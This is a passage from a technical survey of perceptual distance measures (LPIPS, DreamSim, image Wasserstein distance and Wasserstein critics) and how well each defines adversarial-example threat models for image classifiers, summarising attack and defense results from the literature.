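For comparison, Zhang and colleagues calculated how often one person would agree with another. If a fraction $p$ of people pick the first patch, two randomly chosen people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. The average over the six test sets is 73.9%, which they call the human ceiling. A distance can exceed this ceiling, because one that always matches the majority scores 0.8 when $p = 0.8$, while a person scores 0.68 on average.

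| Distance | Kinds of distortion seen in training | Output of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, unweighted | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, fitted weights | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, every layer retrained | 80.6% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
| People | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

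Most of the improvement over $L_2$ comes from the features AlexNet had learned from photographs. The human judgements add less than one point overall. Networks trained on unlabelled images, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, did about as well as the classifiers.

Retraining every layer on the judgements brought AlexNet within two points of the human score on familiar kinds of distortion, but made it worse on the output of real programs than it was with no fitting. The retraining had apparently fitted it to the particular distortions in the dataset. This is a bad sign for adversarial use, because no dataset of ordinary distortions contains adversarial changes.

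The networks' advantage over hand-made measures also depends on the type of distortion. On an older collection of distorted images, unweighted AlexNet did about as well as the best hand-made measure. Zhang and colleagues think the networks do better on BAPPS because it includes geometric changes such as shifts and warps, which SSIM was not designed to handle.

Zhang and colleagues also found that networks with better features for classification tended to make distances that agreed better with human judgements. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that this agreement can fall as classification accuracy rises. One plausible reason is that a very good classifier discards visible details that don't affect the label. The paper also questions whether a perceptual distance needs deep features at all.

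Comparisons often include two other distances from the same period, PieAPP and DISTS. PieAPP learns an error score from people's preferences between pairs of distorted images. DISTS compares the overall statistics of each channel across the image, so its value changes little when one patch of grass replaces another.

### Whole-image distances and DreamSim

A distance trained on small patches has little to go on when two pictures differ in pose, layout or the number of objects. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, therefore started from networks that summarise a whole image as one vector, called an embedding. CLIP learns its embeddings by matching images with their captions, and DINO learns from images without any labels. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, the cosine distance between two images is

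$$D(x,\tilde{x}) = 1 - \frac{\langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle}{\|f(x)\|_2 \, \|f(\tilde{x})\|_2} .$$

The cosine distance between the embeddings $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ is $1 - 24/25 = 0.04$. Between $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ it is 0, because the cosine distance ignores length.

To test and train such distances, Fu and colleagues built a dataset called NIGHTS. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variations generated from the same short prompt. People then chose the variation that was more similar to the reference. The researchers collected these answers over ten rounds and dropped a triplet as soon as two valid answers disagreed. The remaining 20,019 triplets each have at least six votes, all unanimous.

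| Distance | Agreement with people on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| PSNR (a rescaled $L_2$ error) | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| CLIP, best version tested | 83.1% |
| DISTS | 86.0% |
| DINO, best version tested | 90.1% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% |

These figures are not comparable with those from BAPPS. Every NIGHTS label is unanimous, so a perfect distance would score 100%, and the filter removed the 80% of triplets on which people might have hesitated. DreamSim's score of 96.2% therefore shows that it gets clear cases right, but is little evidence of how it handles close ones.

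DreamSim joins the embeddings of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and then tunes the three networks on NIGHTS. Tuning changes under 1% of their parameters. The loss for one triplet is

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_0 - d_1)\,\bar{y}\big),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is 1 if people chose the second variation and $-1$ if they chose the first. Suppose they chose the second. With $d_0 = 0.30$ and $d_1 = 0.28$ the order is correct, but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05 the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect on training.

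Tuning on NIGHTS also improved agreement with human judgements on BAPPS for nearly every network that Fu and colleagues tried, and it brought DreamSim to about the level of LPIPS, which was trained on BAPPS. But agreement fell on THINGS. In that dataset, people see pictures of three different objects and pick the odd one out, so it tests whether a distance groups objects by concept.

The drop fits with how NIGHTS was made. All three images in a triplet come from a prompt that names one category, so people hardly ever had to choose between a variation that kept the object and one that changed it into something else, and DreamSim learned to rank changes in appearance. Someone who wants a threat model that holds the label fixed therefore can't assume that DreamSim will put a label-changing edit far from the original.

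Fu and colleagues also tested which parts of an image most affect DreamSim's rankings by replacing either the background or the main object with random noise. Replacing the background changed fewer rankings, so an attacker constrained by a limit on DreamSim distance can probably alter the background more than the main object.

### What the training rewards

LPIPS and DreamSim are both scored on whether they put two altered versions of an image in the right order. A threat model also needs a radius, which an ordering doesn't supply. DreamSim's loss is the same for distances of 0.08 and 0.02 as for 0.58 and 0.52. In the LPIPS loss, the auxiliary network can compensate if every distance doubles.

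The data contain little information about the point where a change becomes visible. Both datasets have a small second part that tests for "just noticeable differences" by showing two images briefly, one after the other, and asking whether they are the same. People answered "same" for 28% of the distorted patches in BAPPS and for 20% of the NIGHTS variations they saw. So most of the changes were visible even at a glance, whereas the attacks that a perceptual budget is meant to describe should be invisible.

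Both teams kept these answers out of training and used them to check that distances which do well on forced choices also do well here. In BAPPS, the two scores correlated at 0.93 across methods. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes the check as sorting the pairs from most to least similar and seeing whether the pairs that people confuse come first. This tests only the order of the pairs, so a distance could pass with any threshold, or with a different threshold for each image.

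Each forced choice also compares changes to the same original, so the training doesn't require a distance of 0.3 from a portrait to look as large as a distance of 0.3 from a gravel path. LPIPS and DreamSim may still come close to a uniform scale, but that would be a by-product of their features.

The other gap is that neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues searched for images on which the distance was wrong, as an attacker would. Zhang and colleagues chose distortions that resemble the faults of real image software, and Fu and colleagues used whatever the generator produced. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS tracks human judgements across several kinds of adversarial image, which is better evidence for using it to define adversarial examples than any BAPPS score.

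### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work improves the features. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, adversarially trained CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet photographs with an $L_\infty$ budget of $4/255$. They used the cosine similarity of its embeddings without training it on any human judgements. For one CLIP encoder, agreement with human judgements rose from 87.2% to 92.3% on NIGHTS and from 68.2% to 74.1% on BAPPS. DINO also improved, but by less than a percentage point on NIGHTS.

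This result is surprising because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that imperceptible noise can change and keeps those tied to shape and meaning, which people also rely on. The adversarially trained encoders were also far harder to fool than the originals.

After tuning on NIGHTS, the same encoder reached 95.0%, close to the 96.2% of DreamSim, which uses three networks instead of one. Tuning on forced choices did not always help on other tasks. Croce and colleagues built a filter for pornographic images that gives each picture the class of its most similar labelled example. Tuning on NIGHTS reduced the accuracy of the CLIP variant that had been best at this, from 88.6% to 78.4% on unaltered safe images and from 92.2% to 85.0% on unsafe ones. Another variant improved slightly. Croce and colleagues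 suspect that some of these distances overfit to the forced-choice task.

Other papers propose distances that depend less on large classifiers or on average opinion. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* derives its distance from a network trained to remove noise from photographs. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) proposes EDOKS, which is designed to compare geometry and colour transparently. EDOKS nearly matches deep distances on forced choices. *CLPIPS* (2026) adapts LPIPS to individual users, on the grounds that standard measures approximate an average person. For adversarial examples, the average person is arguably the right target, because a threat model should describe what most people would see.

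Learned distances may have little left to gain on ordinary distortions. *JLD* (2026) converts people's quality ratings into forced choices and keeps only the pairs whose ratings differ significantly. Its new distance agrees with people on 93.3% of these pairs, compared with 93.0% for DISTS, which is several years older, 82.9% for the VGG version of LPIPS and 81.2% for PSNR. These figures depend heavily on the set of questions, since PSNR's agreement on NIGHTS was only 57%.

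*FoMo* (2026) addresses the missing common scale. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many steps. If two images share the early steps and then diverge, the step at which they diverge can serve as a label for how different they are. Unlike a forced choice, this label is a number that one can compare across originals. When people compared pairs of images built around different references, their answers agreed with the labels except where two labels were nearly equal. Collecting such answers at scale is very difficult, so *FoMo* repeated the test on 20,000 pairs using established perceptual distances instead of people. Any error those distances share could carry over into the result.

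## Measuring the cost of moving pixels: Wasserstein distance between images

A formula over the pixels completely defines the Wasserstein distance between images, also known as the earth mover's distance. Unlike a learned distance, it does not depend on a starting network or on people's judgements.

One first divides each image by its total brightness. A transport plan $\Pi$ is a table whose entry $\Pi_{ij}$ gives the brightness that travels from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. A second table $C$ gives the cost of each trip, usually the straight-line distance in pixels. The distance between images $x$ and $y$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

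$$d_W(x,y) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = y_j .$$

The constraints require the total brightness sent from each pixel of $x$ to equal that pixel's brightness, and likewise for the total received by each pixel of $y$. Brightness that stays in place adds nothing to the distance.

A row of four pixels has all its brightness in pixel 1. Moving that brightness to pixel 2 gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, and moving it to pixel 4 gives a distance of 3. The $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{2}$ in both cases, because one pixel falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. Moving only a tenth of the brightness from pixel 1 to pixel 2 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. A limit of 0.1 therefore lets an attacker move 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, or 1% of it by ten pixels.

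The shifted stripes are at distance 1 from the original, which is small when the opposite corners of a 32 by 32 image are almost 44 pixels apart. But the blank grey square is at a distance of only 0.5, because half the brightness of each white column stays put and the other half moves one column over. The Wasserstein distance therefore ranks the grey square as closer to the original than the shifted stripes are, as $L_2$ and SSIM do. Erasing fine detail gives a small Wasserstein distance because the brightness moves only a short way.

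### Projecting onto the ball

An attack inside a Wasserstein ball can use PGD, but each projection is an optimisation problem of its own. If $x$ is the original and $w$ is the image after a gradient step, the attacker needs the closest image $z$ to $w$ that some affordable plan can reach from $x$:

$$\min_{z,\,\Pi \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi \text{ carries } x \text{ to } z, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \le \varepsilon .$$

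For one 32 by 32 channel, $\Pi$ has over a million entries, and the attack has to solve the problem again after every step.

Wong and colleagues made this practical by adding an entropy term, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{ij} \Pi_{ij}\log \Pi_{ij}$, to the quantity being minimised. The term is lowest when the plan spreads brightness evenly, so it pulls the answer towards blurred images, less strongly as $\lambda$ grows. In return, the best plan takes a simple form:

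$$\Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i}\, e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1}\, e^{\beta_j} .$$

Instead of a million unknowns there is now one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ per pixel, plus a single number $\psi$ that acts as a price per unit of distance. The algorithm updates them in turn:

1. Set $\alpha$ so that each pixel sends out exactly the brightness it has in $x$.
2. Set $\beta$ so that the brightness arriving at each pixel matches the current projected image, $z_j = w_j - \beta_j/\lambda$.
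3. Compare the plan's total cost with $\varepsilon$. Raise $\psi$ if the plan is too expensive, and lower it, though never below zero, if some of the budget is left over.

Wong and colleagues' algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, repeats these updates until the values settle. The ordinary Sinkhorn iteration, which Marco Cuturi applied to Wasserstein distances in 2013, keeps both images fixed and only alternates between rescaling rows and columns.

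They saved more time with local transport plans, which let brightness move only within a 5 by 5 window around its starting pixel. Each pixel then has 25 possible destinations instead of 1,024. Any plan that obeys this rule is also valid without it, so the resulting image still lies in the ball, and the attacker loses only the ability to move brightness outside the window. On CIFAR-10 the projection usually converged in 30 to 40 iterations, at about 0.02 seconds per iteration for a batch of 100 images.

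### The first results

Wong and colleagues raised the radius step by step until the network misclassified each image. On MNIST, the attack fooled an ordinary network on half the digits at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1. Rounding every pixel to pure black or white, which blocks many attacks on MNIST, hardly helped. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled an ordinary network on a quarter of the images at a radius of 0.01, and at a radius of 0.1 it cut the network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

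Adversarial training seemed to work well against this attack. During training on CIFAR-10, the radius grew from 0.01 to as much as 0.38, so that the network would not fail against attacks slightly beyond a fixed radius. The trained network classified 80.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 76% under attack at radius 0.1. A smaller network, certified against $L_\infty$ changes of $2/255$, also resisted the attack although it was not trained on Wasserstein attacks. Its accuracy was 66% on unaltered images and 61% under attack.

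Certifying a network against Wasserstein changes was harder. Many certification methods start with the range of values each pixel can take and follow those ranges through the network. A small Wasserstein budget lets an attacker empty any single pixel into its neighbours, or fill it from them. Every pixel's range is then so wide that the final bound is useless, even though the budget is too small to change all the pixels that much at once. Wasserstein smoothing, a later certification method, avoids pixel ranges.

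### Why total brightness must stay fixed

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a loophole in the definition. The distance is computed after dividing each image by its total brightness, so an image and a dimmed copy of it are at distance 0. When they divided every pixel of the MNIST test digits by 30, the adversarially trained network of Wong and colleagues misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits.

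At that brightness, a white stroke has a value of about 8 out of 255. People might also struggle to read strokes that dim, so the 86% may overstate how badly the network did. But a distance of 0 is still wrong for a change that large. Hu and colleagues therefore require the altered image to have the same total brightness as the original. Wong and colleagues' attack code already rescaled its output to the original total, so the loophole affected their definition more than their measurements.

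A separate problem was that the code clipped pixel values back to the maximum of 1 when moving brightness into a pixel pushed its value higher. Clipping is harmless under a pixel norm, but under the Wasserstein distance it removes brightness and can push the image out of the ball.

Suppose four pixels in a row have the values $(0.5, 1, 0, 0.5)$, and an attacker moves the 0.5 in pixel 1 to pixel 2. This moves a quarter of the total brightness by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance from the original is 0.25. The result is $(0, 1.5, 0, 0.5)$, which clipping turns into $(0, 1, 0, 0.5)$. Pixel 4 still has the value 0.5, but that is now a third of the total brightness instead of a quarter. After rescaling, the transport plan must also move that extra share to pixel 4, so the distance rises to 0.42.

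Clipping had rarely pushed images out of the ball before, because the attack often used less than half its budget. Once Hu and colleagues strengthened the attack, clipping left images 50% over budget on average, and over 200% in some cases. They fixed this by adding a maximum for each pixel to the projection. This constraint raised the time to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes on one graphics processor. Starting each projection from the final values of the previous one reduced the time to 38 minutes.

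They strengthened the attack by taking much larger steps and by following the gradient itself instead of only its sign. This reduced the average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network from 0.460 to 0.135, with no extra running time. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Wong and colleagues, at a radius of about 0.1, the new attack reduced accuracy to 20%, compared with 82% under the original attack.

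Hu and colleagues then trained their own CIFAR-10 network against the stronger attack, and its accuracy at that radius was 52%. Accuracy fell to 43% at twice the radius and stayed there up to sixteen times the radius. The largest radius is enough to move all of an image's brightness by more than a pixel. This plateau suggests that the attack had stopped finding new adversarial examples, so the network's true accuracy at the larger radii is probably below 43%.

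### A projection that stops short of the budget

A more basic cause of the unused budget than small steps was that projected Sinkhorn moved images too far into the ball. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) tested the algorithm on two random 400-pixel images that were 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give an image exactly 0.5 from the centre, but projected Sinkhorn returned images between 0.267 and 0.437 away, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555 from the centre.

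The entropy term causes this. When the attacked image is still close to the original, the squared error in the projection problem is nearly zero, so the entropy term dominates and pulls the transport plan towards spreading mass evenly. If the attack takes small steps, each projection moves the image back towards the centre and undoes the progress. This explains why larger steps helped Hu and colleagues so much. Reducing the weight of the entropy term makes the projection more accurate, but slows the algorithm and eventually causes numerical errors.

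Wu and colleagues instead optimise the transport plan directly and obtain the attacked image by adding up the brightness that arrives at each pixel. The plan only has to account for exactly the brightness in each original pixel and keep the total transport cost within the budget.

Their first method, dual projection, solves the projection exactly by searching for the right penalty per unit of distance. For each guess, it subtracts the penalty times the distance from each entry of the plan, then finds the closest valid split of each pixel's brightness. This is fast because it can handle every pixel separately. If the resulting plan exceeds the limit on total transport, the penalty was too low; otherwise it was too high. Each guess halves the range of possible penalties, and about 15 guesses are enough.

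Their other method uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection. At each step it approximates the loss by a straight slope, finds the affordable plan $\hat\Pi$ that climbs the slope furthest, and moves part of the way towards it:

$$\Pi^{(t+1)} = (1-\eta_t)\,\Pi^{(t)} + \eta_t\,\hat\Pi, \qquad \eta_t = \tfrac{2}{t+1} .$$

If two transport plans stay within the transport limit, any weighted average of them does too, so the attack stays inside the Wasserstein ball. Finding $\hat\Pi$ still involves a small entropy term, but it does little harm here.

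The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under each attack. The projected Sinkhorn column shows the strongest setting that ran without numerical errors.

| Images and radius | No attack | Projected Sinkhorn | Dual projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 98.9% | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 94.8% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
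| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 94.8% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet (100 photographs), 0.005 | 72.0% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The comparison gives projected Sinkhorn an advantage, because Wu and colleagues let it exceed the maximum pixel value but kept their own attacks within it. Even so, on CIFAR-10 their attacks did about as much damage with a budget of 0.005 as Wong and colleagues had reported with a budget of 0.1. A budget of 0.005 lets an attacker move 0.5 per cent of the image's brightness by one pixel.

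The new methods were also faster. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, one iteration of dual projection ran five to seven times faster than one of projected Sinkhorn, and the Frank-Wolfe step was two to three times faster than dual projection. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where it depended on the graphics processor. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes another faster method, which optimises over flows of brightness, where projection takes less computation. In initial experiments it was about 160 times faster per image than the attack of Wong and colleagues, though its changes were about 1.2 times as large.

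Most of the apparent success of adversarial training disappeared under the stronger attacks. The MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained against projected Sinkhorn was 86.5% accurate under that attack at radius 0.5, but 0.6% accurate under dual projection. At radius 0.1 its accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary network, so training against a weak attack had made it easier to fool. An MNIST network trained with the Frank-Wolfe attack was 59.7% accurate at radius 0.5 under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, Frank-Wolfe training raised accuracy at radius 0.005 from 41.2% to 56.8%.

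Wu and colleagues also found that a strong entropy term had caused the perturbations in the original paper to follow the outlines of objects. This pattern had made the distance attractive because it suggested that the Wasserstein ball captured something about image content. A strong entropy term spreads every pixel's brightness to its neighbours. In flat regions these exchanges cancel out, while at an edge brightness flows from the light side to the dark side, so the perturbation traces the edge. With accurate optimisation the outlines disappeared, and the attack moved only a few pixels. When Wu and colleagues strengthened the entropy term again, the outlines came back.

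### Comparing patches instead of pixels

Moving an object across a photograph produces a large image Wasserstein distance, even if people would still call it the same scene. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense*, therefore compare the patches in two images and ignore where the patches are. They cut both images into small patches at several scales, then match the patches of one image to those of the other so that the $L_1$ distance between matched patches is as small as possible. This is the general Wasserstein formula with $p = 1$, where $U$ and $V$ are now patches and the distance between them is $L_1$.

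Swapping the left and right halves of a picture gives a distance of 0, because both versions contain the same patches. That seems reasonable for a landscape, but if the picture shows the number 12 and no patch is larger than one digit, the swap turns it into 21 and the distance is still 0.

Solving the matching problem exactly at every step would be too slow, so Wang and colleagues estimate the distance with a Wasserstein critic that scores patches. They train a generator network to produce altered images that fool the classifier while keeping the critic's estimate low. Given a photograph of a volcano, the generator produced scenes with one or more volcanoes of different sizes, shapes and positions. Such images may keep the label, but they are clearly different from the original.

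The attack succeeded on every image tested against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier (an Inception-v3 network), while the Frank-Wolfe attack of Wu and colleagues succeeded on 76.2%. These figures do not show which distance makes the better threat model, because the generator has no fixed distance budget and the distance is only one term in its loss. Wang and colleagues found that the distance between the finished images and their originals was almost 0, but training had pushed the generator towards that result, so it is little evidence of what people see.

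Training against these images gave mixed results on ten ImageNet classes, nearly all of them landscapes or buildings. Compared with ordinary PGD training, it raised one network's accuracy under the Frank-Wolfe attack from 53.2% to 63.4% but lowered another's from 54.4% to 52.0%.

Some recent work sets its Wasserstein budget on the whole dataset rather than on each image. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) trains classifiers this way, and in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) the attacker can divide the weight of one data point among several altered versions. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses the distance between two images, but its attack searches pixel by pixel for an image as far from the original as possible.

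### What the distance rewards and misjudges

The image Wasserstein distance gives lower values to changes that move brightness a short way, such as small shifts, rotations and distortions. These changes were the main argument for using it, but they far exceed the budgets that matter in practice. Hu and colleagues measured a distance of 1.0 when they shifted CIFAR-10 images by 5% of their width, and 0.8 when they rotated them by five degrees. Both distances are at least 160 times the budget of 0.005 with which Wu and colleagues reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 3.4%.

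An attacker can do a lot with a small budget because nearby pixels do not have to move together. A real shift moves everything in the same direction, whereas an attack can use its whole budget on the few pixels that affect the classifier most. Hu and colleagues considered limiting how much the direction and length of the moves may vary across the image, which would leave a pure shift unaffected. But this limit is not convex, so it does not fit easily into the projection methods.

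Training against Wasserstein attacks therefore did little to help networks classify images with ordinary shifts and rotations. On CIFAR-10 images shifted by 20% of their width, the network of Hu and colleagues scored 81.7%, compared with 93.6% for an ordinary network. The main exception was blur, where accuracy at the mildest level rose from 35.1% to 69.5%. This may be partly because their projection still contained an entropy term, so the network had trained on images with some blur.

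Wasserstein distance also handles colour poorly. All these pixel-moving attacks transport brightness within the red, green and blue channels separately, so no transport plan can turn red into blue. Shifting only the red channel by a pixel leaves coloured fringes around objects, but if the channels are equally bright, the distance is a third of that for shifting the whole picture. If a definition rescales each channel separately and fixes only the combined total, strengthening the red and weakening the blue by the same amount gives a distance of zero.

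Requiring equal total brightness also excludes harmless changes. A 1% brighter copy of a photograph lies outside the ball at any radius, though few people would notice the difference.

The same budget can also allow very different amounts of movement in different images. If a white digit on a black background contains as much brightness as 100 white pixels, shifting it by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1. If the picture is inverted, so that the digit is black on white, the same shift moves the same amount of brightness, but the total brightness is now 684 instead of 100. The distance drops to about 0.15, although people would see the same movement in both pictures.

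The distance also does not take into account what an image shows. Turning a handwritten 5 into a 6 might require moving the brightness of five white pixels an average of four pixels to close a gap. If the digit's total brightness equals that of 100 white pixels, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2, well within the radius of 0.5 used in the MNIST experiments. Moving the same brightness just as far along a stroke, where it changes nothing important, would give the same Wasserstein distance.

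The Wasserstein distance is not trained, so it has no feature network whose errors an attacker could exploit, and anyone can work out its blind spots from the formula, as Hu and colleagues did with dimming. But using human judgements to correct those blind spots requires changing the formula, and the obvious part to change is the cost table $C$. Wong and colleagues tried raising its pixel distances to higher powers, up to the fifth, which penalizes long moves disproportionately. This made the attacked images look blockier but otherwise made no significant difference.

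## Training a Wasserstein critic and reading its score

A Wasserstein critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between two collections of images and also gives each image a score. This score could measure realism, because a high score should mean that an image resembles real photographs.

### From discriminator to critic

Critics come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts $D$ to raise, and $G$ to lower, the quantity

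$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))] .$$

A discriminator that gives every image a 0.5 probability of being real scores $-1.39$. One that gives real images 0.9 and generated images 0.2 scores $-0.33$, and a perfect discriminator scores 0.

With the best possible discriminator, this quantity measures how much the two distributions differ, through the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, showed the weakness of that measure with two parallel lines a distance $\theta$ apart, one holding the real data and the other the generated data. The divergence is the same for every $\theta$ except zero, so moving the lines closer together does not reduce it until they coincide. Similarly, a well-trained discriminator's output is almost flat around the generated images, which leaves the generator with hardly any gradient to follow.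 The Wasserstein-1 distance between the lines is $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as they approach.

A critic drops the logarithms and may output any number. Its training widens the gap between the average score of real images and that of generated ones. Multiplying every score by ten would widen the gap tenfold, so the critic also needs a Lipschitz bound. With a bound of 1, the scores of two images may differ by at most the distance between them. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality states that the largest gap under this bound equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the real distribution $P_r$ and the generated distribution $P_g$:

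$$W_1(P_r, P_g) = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_r}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_g}[f(x)] .$$

If a transport plan moves an image by a distance of 5, the score changes by at most 5. The gap between the average scores is therefore at most the average distance that any plan moves the images, and the smallest such average is the Wasserstein distance. Some function always reaches this limit, which is the harder part of the theorem to prove. If the Lipschitz bound is $K$ instead of 1, the largest gap is $K$ times the Wasserstein distance.

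### Keeping the slope within its bound

Arjovsky and colleagues trained their networks with the following loop:

1. Draw 64 real images and generate 64 others.
2. Subtract the average score of the generated images from that of the real ones, and change the critic's weights to increase the difference.
3. Restore the Lipschitz bound.
4. After five rounds of these steps, update the generator once so that its images score higher.

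Someone who only wants a critic can skip the last step and use a fixed collection of flawed images in place of a generator's output.

For the third step, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to the range from $-0.01$ to $0.01$. This limits the network's slope, but nobody knows the exact limit, so the gap estimates an unknown multiple of the Wasserstein distance. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough. If the range is wide, the weights take a long time to reach its limits, and if it is narrow, the gradients can vanish in a deep network.

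Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty later in 2017. They subtract

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

from the gap, usually with $\lambda = 10$. Each $\hat x$ is a random blend of a real and a generated image, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other. The penalty pushes the slope towards exactly 1 because an optimal critic has that slope all along the line between two images that the cheapest plan pairs up. Since nobody knows the cheapest plan during training, the method pairs images at random. It therefore also asks for a slope of 1 in places where the theory only requires at most 1. A variant penalises only slopes above 1.

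The gradient penalty is only a soft limit on the critic's slope, and it is applied only at blends of real and generated images. An attacked photograph is usually not such a blend, so the slope there may be well above 1.

Spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits how quickly the critic's score can change, and the limit holds for every input. It divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. No layer can then increase the distance between two inputs, and neither can the whole network if the activation functions between the layers don't.

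The drawback is that the critic's actual slope may be far below the limit. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged. Normalisation divides both layers by 2, so together they now shrink every vector to a quarter of its length. Unless training finds weights whose directions of greatest stretch line up from layer to layer, the critic will underestimate the distance.

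### What the score leaves open

Suppose that on a number line all real data are at 0 and all generated data are at 3. Everything has to move 3 units, so the Wasserstein distance is 3. Two different critics reach the maximal gap:

| Input | $f(x) = -x$ | $f(x) = -\lvert x\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (real) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (generated) | $-3$ | $-3$ |
| $-2$ (neither) | $+2$ | $-2$ |

Both critics are perfectly trained, yet one gives the point $-2$ a higher score than the real data and the other gives it a lower score. Training determines the score only between 0 and 3, where it must fall by 1 per unit. At $-2$, any score from $-2$ to $2$ is compatible with the maximal gap. At 5, any score from $-5$ to $-1$ is possible, so a point can be farther from the real data than the generator's output and still score higher. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*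 (Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu, 2022) gives another example of an optimal critic whose highest scores lie away from the real data.

The score also depends on the generator. If the generated data were at $-3$ instead, $f(x) = x$ would be an optimal critic, and it would score the point 3 above the real data. Adding a constant to every score leaves the gap unchanged, so a score has no meaning by itself. Scores only rank images by how real they are according to a critic trained against one particular generator.

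This dependence can be useful when the flaws are known in advance. *Convergent regularization in inverse problems and linear plug-and-play denoisers* (2023) describes critics that penalise the noise and artefacts of a particular image reconstruction method because those flaws were in the training data. But an attacker can introduce flaws that the generator never produced.

A better generator can also make the critic less informative. If the generator became perfect, the two distributions would be identical and the largest possible gap would be 0. Every function with a slope of at most 1 would then be optimal, including one that gives all images the same score.

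Petzka and colleagues saw something similar in the published critic of ProGAN, a GAN that generates faces. Its scores for 5,000 real and 5,000 generated faces overlapped heavily, although people could often easily tell which were generated. They continued training both networks, with the critic's learning rate set to five times the generator's, and the scores for real and generated faces then separated better. When they trained only the critic, it gave high scores to more unrealistic images. It also gave higher scores to brightly lit images, so raising the score made faces extremely bright and biased the results towards white people.

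A critic is a no-reference measure, so its score cannot show how much an attacker has changed an image. The difference between two images' scores, $|f(x) - f(x')|$, is not a reliable distance either, because the Lipschitz bound makes it only a lower bound on $\|x - x'\|$. If $f(x) = -|x|$, for example, the points 2 and $-2$ have the same score although they are 4 apart. A small colour image has 3,072 values and only one score, so there are usually 3,071 independent directions in which a small change hardly affects the score. A limit on the score difference would let an attacker replace the panda with a bus, as long as both photographs had the same score.

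The score can also change a lot when the image looks the same. When Petzka and colleagues slightly changed the random numbers fed into ProGAN's generator, the score moved across much of its range without a significant visible change in the face.

The size of the images is one possible reason. If every value changes by $\epsilon$, a critic with slope 1 can change its score by up to $\epsilon\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of values. The faces have $3 \times 1024^2$ values each, so changing every value by 0.0564 can move the score by up to 100. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of $8/255$ could move the score by at most 1.7 for a 32 by 32 image and 56 for one of these faces. A Lipschitz bound therefore limits the score much less for large images.

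### When a critic measures distance from real images

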